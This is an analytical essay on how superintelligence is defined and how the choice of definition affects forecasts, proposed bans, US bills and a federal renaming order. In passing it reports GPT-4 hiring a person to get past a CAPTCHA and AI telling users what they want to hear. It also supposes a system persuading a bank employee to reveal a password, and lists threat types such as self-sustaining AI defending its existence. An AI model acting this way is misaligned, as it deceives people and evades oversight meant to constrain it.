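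The best reason for a strict definition is that it gives us a word for the point at which a machine no longer depends on people. As long as people are better at something important, a machine with plans of its own has to work with them or around them. That dependence ends once the machine is far better at virtually everything. AlphaFold is nowhere near that point. It predicts protein shapes better than any biologist, but somebody still has to decide which proteins to study and turn the results into a drug.

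The strict meaning is also still common. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a system that exceeds the best humans "across nearly all cognitive domains". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports a warning from Alexandr Wang of Meta about AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang wrote this two days after the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but he still described superintelligence as something that would arrive soon.

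Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligent system to make a few mistakes that no person would, though Yudkowsky's stricter one might not. Image classifiers can make such mistakes, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, and researchers can cause them by changing a picture in ways people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A system could make a few of them and still greatly exceed people at vision overall. Bostrom's definition does rule out a system that does worse than people in whole domains, apart from the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

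### Is superintelligence already here?

In an essay for Asia Times in early 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that AI "is already superintelligent". He accepted that its abilities are uneven but pointed out that people's are too. He noted that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and that his pet rabbit is better than he is at telling sounds apart. He argued that nobody concludes from such weaknesses that humans aren't truly intelligent, and that they didn't stop humans from taking over the planet.

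Smith's main argument is that a system can surpass people by combining superhuman abilities with human-level ones. Computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades, but people didn't call them intelligent because they couldn't use language or handle concepts. Language models added those abilities at roughly human level. The combined system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions, which no person can do. It can also be an expert in every subject at once, whereas a person can manage one or two.

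He also suggests that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at some things, such as recommending a film, because people may already be close to the best possible performance. If he is right, these domains are like tic-tac-toe, and it would be unfair to deny that a machine is superintelligent because it lacks a large lead in them.

Smith describes something close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. But a speed superintelligence would be as broad as a human mind, and Smith's essay suggests that AI wasn't. He bets that AI could defeat humanity and take control of the Earth if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the industry that produces AI. Long-term memory is a cognitive ability, unlike robots and factories. Being unable to remember what you did last month is a much bigger weakness than hearing less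 well than a rabbit.

The animal comparison shows that a species can dominate without being best at everything, which is consistent with Bostrom's definition. It doesn't show that a system could have any number of gaps and still count as superintelligent. Humans outperform chimpanzees in nearly every domain that matters to either species, so by analogy they would pass a "virtually all" test despite doing worse on working memory.

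Other claims that superintelligence exists rely on a different meaning of the word. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who thinks collective systems have been superintelligent for thousands of years. Bostrom's 1998 definition ruled out such collectives, and if the word covers ancient societies, we learn little about a new machine by calling it superintelligent.

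The business professor Ethan Mollick made a more cautious claim in April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to tell where they could be trusted. "Jagged superintelligence" would be a fairer name than "superintelligence" for what Smith describes, because the adjective warns the reader about the gaps.

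### Savants and strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) proposes the category "savant systems" for AI with some extreme abilities and some serious deficits compared with ordinary people. Her examples of deficits include inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear. Unlike a chess program, a savant system can work across many subjects, so she considers it a general intelligence. She calls any AI that is either a savant system or a superintelligence "hyperintelligent", and concludes that hyperintelligent AI already exists.

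Schneider thinks that "strict AGI", meaning AI that behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks, may never exist. A chatbot can already write a ten-page paper in seconds. Its makers would have to remove that ability to make it perform like a person, and no company would do this just to satisfy a definition. A savant system could therefore become a superintelligence as developers fix its deficits, without ever having been humanlike. What she calls the "Standard View" instead holds that AI will first reach strict AGI and then improve itself into a superintelligence. Anyone who relied on that view and waited for a humanlike machine as a warning would miss the arrival of superintelligence.

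Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and they also propose "jettisoning" the whole progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". In their view, every intelligence is narrow in some ways. Humans, for example, can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

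Another argument for dropping the labels is practical. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, writes that the different definitions of AGI once seemed likely to be met at about the same time, so the vagueness did little harm. With jagged abilities, AI could meet some definitions long before others. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was a decade or more away.

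These are good reasons to stop treating AGI as a stage that AI must pass through, but weaker reasons to give up the word "superintelligence". Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that savant-like AI is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks, and to predict this they have to be able to say what a superintelligence would be. They may be right that one is unlikely, but we still need the word to state the disagreement.

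They predicted in February 2026 that people would keep some advantages for as long as human and AI minds have different architectures. That prediction also looks less safe now, because some advantages have disappeared quickly. By November a model had a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, on which every leading model had scored below 1% when the test came out. People will probably always be able to find some odd task that a given model fails, but "virtually all" allows for a few of those.

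Unlike a strict definition, "hyperintelligence" is so broad that it tells us very little about a system. It covers both the chatbots of 2024 and a machine that outclasses humanity at everything. Schneider's other term, "savant", is more informative, especially with a list of the system's deficits.

### Learning speed instead of breadth

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI research has the wrong target. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper.

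They start by denying that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him. They argue that we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people. Evolution made us good at tasks that mattered for survival, and we don't notice how much we can't do.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argued that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

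Bostrom's definition of superintelligence uses human performance as the level to beat, and a machine could beat it whether or not humans are general. The dispute over whether humans are general matters more for AGI, because generality is part of the term.

Their case for specialisation begins with the "No Free Lunch" theorem. No learning method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, a method that expects the future to resemble the past does well in a world where it does, but equally badly in a world where patterns always reverse. Any advantage must therefore come from fitting a particular kind of problem. They add that resources are limited, so a system that devotes them all to one task should beat a system that spreads them over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which was built for one scientific problem, predicting how proteins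 fold, and they argue that the AI that does this shouldn't also be the one that does household chores.

The theorem is weaker support than it appears, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including endless ones with no pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so a system that learns logic, language and planning can use them in law, medicine and engineering.

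A result from 2026 also counts against a simple version of the argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, a model that also writes emails and software. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often specialise internally by sending different queries to different sets of parameters, which they explicitly allow for. But if one system can contain all the specialists it needs, specialisation is a way to achieve breadth rather than an alternative to it.

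SAI is a very broad standard because it requires a system to be *able to learn* to beat humans at any human task, though the system doesn't have to be good at all of them now. Suppose a machine is a poor negotiator today but could become the world's best within a week. It fails Bostrom's definition today but could still be an SAI. For many purposes, the SAI standard is more useful, since a weakness that people rely on could be gone in a week.

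Learning speed is therefore a good addition to a capability profile. For each weak domain, evaluators could report how long the system takes to reach human level and at what cost. They would also need to report whether it learns on the job or only when engineers retrain it, because engineers can decline to retrain it. Evaluators would still have to choose which domains to test, since a system may learn games in minutes but never learn tact. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks have enough "utility" to count.

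### Can strengths cover for gaps?

Much of this disagreement is about whether strengths can compensate for gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, meaning that strengths usually can't compensate. Most real tasks use several abilities at once. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and a system that lacks any one of them can't follow the story, however good the others are.

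Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint about "capability contortions" applies here too. Giving a model a search engine, for example, hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can keep updating. Search mostly helps with the first. They suggest that a real solution to the second might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it works. They also warn that people who mistake workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

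But an engine is sealed, and a mind isn't. The mathematician Leonhard Euler was almost blind for the last years of his life and went on producing a great deal of mathematics by dictating it to assistants. His sight was very poor, yet it hardly limited his work, because other people could do the reading and writing for him. An AI system has at least three ways to do something similar:

- **Tools:** a calculator, database or specialist program does what the model can't.
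- **Copies:** several instances divide the work and check each other.
- **People:** users, employees or strangers supply the missing ability.

Tools compensate for a weak spot best when someone can state exactly what is missing. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, but no comparable program exists for recognising promising research ideas. Running several copies of a model helps catch random errors. If each copy misses an error 10% of the time and three copies miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and if they all misread the same kind of diagram, adding more copies won't correct the mistake.

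People can fill in for an AI on almost any task they still do better, but they are slow. Suppose an AI works 1,000 times faster than people and can do 95% of a project, leaving 5% to a human helper. By Amdahl's formula, the project goes about 20 times faster than it would with people alone. If the helper has to do 20%, it goes only about five times faster, and speeding up the AI further would hardly change that. A fivefold speedup falls short of the tenfold speed advantage that Genewein and colleagues suggest for superintelligence.

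An AI system could make up for a weakness by getting outside help. Schneider's paper mentions that GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. She also argues that people, AI services and connected devices are merging into "global brain" networks, whose parts supply each other with information or computation. In such a network, one model's weakness would matter only if no other part could make up for it.

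Whether help from people should count towards the AI's own ability depends on how hard the helper is to replace. The Riemann proof is a difficult case. Alpöge, a professional mathematician, says he guided Claude through it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. If only a few hundred people could have given Alpöge's guidance, an expert filled a real gap in the AI's ability. But the same article mentions a 16-year-old who generated solutions to some open problems with an AI pipeline on her laptop. If almost anyone can fill the gap, the AI no longer depends on any particular person.

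### A superhuman mathematician that forgets

Imagine a system that is far better than any human at mathematics and persuasion and about as good as a capable adult at most other things. Every Monday it loses all memory of the previous week. Whether this matters depends on the job:

| Job | How much the memory gap matters | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in two days | hardly at all | nothing needed |
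| Persuade a stranger in one conversation | hardly at all | nothing needed |
| Develop a new field of mathematics over three years | a lot | notes, a library of checked proofs |
| Negotiate a treaty over six months | a lot | transcripts, a human aide |
| Become better at its job through experience | almost completely | retraining by its developers |

Notes help with the three-year project, but they accumulate. Suppose each week's work produces notes that take two hours to read. After ten weeks the system would need 20 hours a week to catch up, and after 84 weeks it would need all 168. It could write summaries instead, but it would have to guess which details would matter. It could also search the notes, but if it has forgotten a failed approach, it may not know to search for it.

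Mathematics suits this kind of help unusually well. Once a computer has checked a theorem, the system can rely on it without remembering the proof. Copies of the system could also help if they lost their memories on different days and each briefed the next.

Negotiation is harder to do from notes. A file can record what the other side conceded in March, but a good negotiator also learns to sense when a particular person is bluffing, and may not be able to put that into words. Such skills don't transfer well through notes, just as a trainee can't become a surgeon by reading a surgeon's diary. But a system that is superhuman at persuasion should easily find an aide who will stay with it for six months and remember things for it, so in this case one of its strengths does help with its weakness.

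So the engine comparison holds for the last job in the table but not for the first two. The gap makes no difference to some work, makes other work slower and more error-prone, and prevents learning from experience almost entirely. Goldfeder and colleagues should therefore regard it as a very serious defect, since a system that loses each new skill within a week can't be said to adapt. Schneider would call a system with this gap a savant system.

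The system isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires a large lead over people in virtually all domains. Even with a perfect memory, it would be far ahead of people in three domains and level with them in the rest. Compensating for a weak domain can bring it up to an acceptable standard without producing the large lead that the definition requires.

### Dangerous systems that fail the test

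This forgetful system could still do enormous harm. It might break the mathematics behind an encryption scheme, then persuade a bank employee to reveal a password. A critic could fairly object that a strict breadth test would class it as not superintelligent, along with a pocket calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues list seven types of AI that matter strategically, and say that some of them could arrive before or after AGI:

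| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Self-sustaining AI | operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| AGI | match a well-educated adult's range and level of ability |
| Recursive AI | do all of AI research and development without people, creating much more advanced AI |
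| Superintelligence | greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest |
| Replacement AI | do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones |

Pandemic AI needs the least breadth and could be useless at music, humour and reading faces. Producing a pathogen takes laboratory work, but a malicious user could do that part, so a person would again be covering a gap in the system's abilities. Cyberwarfare AI needs planning and perhaps some skill at deceiving people, and it could keep its records in files. Self-sustaining AI probably needs more breadth, since it has to deal with whatever happens without help. But it doesn't have to be better than people at any of this. Some animals and many criminal gangs support and defend themselves without exceptional intelligence.

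Recursive AI is the most important type for a definition based on breadth, because it could turn a narrow lead into a broad one, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof brings this closer, in a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce something that is.

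The argument is strong for the parts of AI research that have a clear score, such as making a training run cheaper. It is less convincing for choosing which ideas to pursue, because a good choice is harder to check, and models did worse than people at judging research proposals in the TASTE experiment. A system with poor judgement can make up for it by trying everything, as long as each trial takes little computation. A failed proof in mathematics wastes only computing time, but testing an idea about AI can mean training a large model. This might slow a recursive AI considerably without stopping it.

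The objection shows that an AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent, just as a virus can kill millions without any intelligence. But that isn't a good reason to loosen the definition. If we called every AI that could cause a catastrophe superintelligent, the term would include an AI that could design viruses but couldn't hold a conversation, and we would need another word for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

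It is better to test for each danger separately and to consider the full capability profile. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make a similar case for measuring how jagged leading models are, partly for safety. Wang also treats the dangers separately. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of either a superintelligence or "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which could begin while AI still had many weak spots.

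## How does the choice of definition change forecasts and rules?

Forecasters and lawmakers have to define superintelligence before they can predict when it will arrive or ban it, and small differences in wording can have large effects. The clearest measurement of these effects comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

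### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, and described that milestone in two ways. They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both versions, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

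Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for automating every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. This order seems wrong, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap also appeared in 2022, when the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a still earlier survey, in which 352 researchers on average put full automation of labour 122 years away.

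Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons:

- Before the occupations question, people had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made the whole milestone seem further off.
- Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
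- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some people may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The assumption about disruption can hardly explain 69 years by itself, unless many researchers expected a catastrophe. The other explanations are all plausible, and the survey can't separate them.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both groups were given the same definition of the tasks milestone, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34.

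The survey's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That would have been 2050, three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in about three years. But the wording effect doesn't depend on whether either date was right.

Neither version matches Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because thousands of narrow programs, each the best at one task, could meet both descriptions without any single system being broadly intelligent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that explicitly allowed for this. Respondents predicted when machines would "collectively" do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That wording also lowers the human baseline and lets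 machines fall short on nearly a tenth of the tasks.

### What current forecasts would count as success

Forecasters attach dates to different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by an AI timeline, including the arrival of a particular ability, the point at which people can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, is more precise than most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, date two milestones:

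- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly, a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

They think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

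A SAR could be very bad at negotiation or poetry, so it wouldn't necessarily be superintelligent. TED-AI has the breadth and is better than the best people, but its definition doesn't require it to be *much* better. So it would count as ASI on the "Levels of AGI" scale but might not meet Bostrom's definition. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which is a narrower test because people do most of their comforting, joking and child-rearing outside the office.

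Other forecasts use vaguer terms. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Without a definition, "superhuman" could mean better than a typical adult or better than every expert. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and five thousand would be mid-2038.

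A long-running question on Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first general AI and the first superintelligence. To count as a superintelligence, a system must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. This includes playing sport and preparing food, though the system may design other machines for these tasks. The definition is stricter than Bostrom's about physical skills but looser about how much better than people the system must be.

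Evidence could settle some of these forecasts much better than others:

| Forecast | What would help to settle it | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| SAR in 2027 | how much research slows down without people | a company's hypothetical choice |
| TED-AI before 2028 | contests with top experts on a fixed list of tasks | which tasks to list, and what "virtually all" allows |
| The Metaculus question | demonstrations against the best people in many fields | whether a few failures matter |
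| Sentinel, about 2028 | depends on what "superhuman" covers | the same |
| Altman, "a few thousand days" | nothing, since he allowed for a longer wait | nearly everything |

The SAR milestone is harder to test than it appears. No company has to choose between its AI and the best human researchers, and a company that could do without people might still keep them for legal reasons or to supervise. The project had similar trouble with an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what METR time horizon would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers.

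The faster AI progresses after the first milestone, the less the choice of definition changes the forecast date. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to build better AI, which would quickly lead to TED-AI or full superintelligence. In that case, choosing a different milestone would move the date by months rather than by the 69 years in the survey. But if AI improves slowly in domains where its answers are hard to check, a SAR could arrive many years before a system that beats people at virtually everything.

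### Calls for a ban

A campaign can succeed without an exact definition. In October 2025, public figures began signing a Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

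The statement doesn't define superintelligence, but its short preface roughly does. The preface, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition but sets a stricter human baseline. However, it is easy to quote the statement without the preface. A draft bill to halt data-centre construction, which Sanders's Senate office (2026) published in March, quotes only the call for a prohibition. The organisers' polling found 64% support for their position and 5% for the status quo, but respondents may have had very different kinds of AI in mind.

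In a bill, the wording matters more. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions, or that someone could easily modify to meet them:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
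2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second condition describes AGI rather than superintelligence, because a system only has to match people, and "most" domains could mean just over half. The bill doesn't specify which humans it means. The third condition narrows the definition, but words like "potentially" and "plausibly" would leave much open to legal dispute.

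These weaknesses matter less because the definition doesn't trigger the bill's main duties, which apply to any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would then advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and what to do about it, with nationalisation among the options. In March 2026 the bill was still in committee and had just gained a new co-sponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

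Sanders and Casar announced a far more drastic bill in September 2026, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban the development of any system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or is capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

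On a natural reading, the breadth test already covers leading AI systems, because they can match an ordinary adult across a broad range of tasks, including conversation, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and unfamiliar games. The press release for the same bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, instead refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under that wording, a machine exactly as capable as a person would be legal, although the summary would ban it. The final wording may be more careful, since the full text wasn't yet public when the bill was announced, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

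### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

That same month the US government started using the word to mean AI in general. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but not statutes.

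Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence. It matches the existing US legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Spam filters therefore count as Super Intelligence, because they predict which emails are junk.

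The White House says it chose the new term because it better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. According to the order, today's leading systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined "artificial intelligence", and help people do things that were previously impossible. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), instead describes the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

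Even if the White House is right about leading systems, its reason doesn't justify applying the name to every other kind of AI. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the new term reflects where AI is already heading. But he also defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds "across virtually every field", and the order doesn't require that of the systems it covers.

Technology executives signed a separate "SI" accord on the day of the order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). AI companies more often write "superintelligence" as one word, and Giella reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically still use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

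California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an order of his own, telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a leading model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", but half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" still have "AI" in their names.

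Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That definition could reduce confusion if it reserved the term for systems far beyond human ability. If it keeps the order's meaning, a senator who proposes to ban superintelligence and an official who promotes "Super Intelligence" in schools will mean very different things by almost the same term, and a voter could reasonably conclude that the senator wants to ban chatbots.

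### Criteria for a workable definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes five criteria for judging definitions of AGI, each rated low, partial or high. They apply equally well to superintelligence:

- **A usable test:** competent evaluators should be able to agree on whether a system passes. They would struggle with "a broad range of domains", since nobody has specified how broad is broad enough.
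- **Breadth fixed in advance:** nobody should be able to choose or change the domains after seeing how a system performs. The Risk Evaluation Act gives only a few examples, such as decision-making and learning, and Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't name any domains.
- **A position on autonomy:** the definition should state whether a system has to pursue goals by itself or only has to answer prompts. The Risk Evaluation Act does this, but the preface to the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't.
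- **A clear baseline:** "all humans" in the preface is much clearer than "human cognitive performance" in the two bills.
- **Stability:** the same rule should give comparable results over time, and revisions shouldn't change the verdict on systems that evaluators have already tested.

The paper adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule. These questions matter for superintelligence because a company that is raising money has a reason to announce it early, but a company has a reason never to admit it if it would then have to destroy its system.

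The paper applies the criteria to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only a definition based on task performance supports the claim. Such definitions also score badly, because they let the person making the claim choose both the tasks and the humans the system is compared with. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so independent evaluators might rate them differently.

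The executive order shows why a definition needs more than one of these qualities. Its definition would be easy to apply, but it is useless for identifying a superintelligence because it has no breadth requirement or human baseline.

### Too early or too late

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* presents criteria for publicly judging whether AGI has arrived. According to the paper, a definition meant to trigger protective action should take effect early and accept some false alarms, which a definition meant for public judgments cannot do. This conflict is the main difficulty in using superintelligence as a legal threshold.

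The imaginary systems compared earlier show how much the wordings differ. System A is better than almost anyone alive in four of six domains and below average in the other two. System B is like a person who is very good at everything. A third system, described below, can only design dangerous viruses.

| Definition | System A | System B | Virus designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | no | no | no |
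| Preface to the Statement on Superintelligence | no | no | no |
| Risk Evaluation Act, second condition only | yes | yes | no |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, breadth test | yes | yes | no |
| Executive order | yes | yes | yes |

Under Sanders and Casar's breadth test, somebody could go to prison for building System B, even though it is no more intelligent than many living people. The virus designer could be the most dangerous of the three, but the only definition that covers it also covers spam filters. Lawmakers need separate tests for dangerous systems that lack breadth, and Sanders and Casar do propose an agency that would look for dangerous capabilities directly.

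A strict breadth test has the opposite problem: a regulator might be unable to prove that a system qualified until long after it did, because nobody can yet measure a system in every domain against a proper human baseline. METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can handle, has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a regulator took a year to test a system and act, the newest systems could by then handle tasks about ten times as long.

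Developers could also avoid a strict test on purpose. If the law covered only systems that beat people in at least 95% of domains, and it listed ten, a company could escape by leaving its system bad at one, for example by not training it on music. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipate this by including AI that someone could "easily" modify to meet their conditions, and Sanders and Casar use similar wording. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the loose breadth test in the Sanders and Casar summary even looser.

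A law can reduce the conflict by having more than one threshold. The Risk Evaluation Act comes close to this, with a low threshold for compulsory testing and a separate definition for any action Congress takes on superintelligence. The testing threshold can be crude because a false alarm means some extra time and paperwork for the developer. A definition used to close a company or imprison its engineers must be much more exact.

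Computing power is convenient for the first stage because developers can estimate it before they start training, but it measures ability poorly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A system that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶, the bill's threshold, in a year and a third of that the year after. The developer could then build an equally capable system without having to submit it for testing. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, but the change would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.
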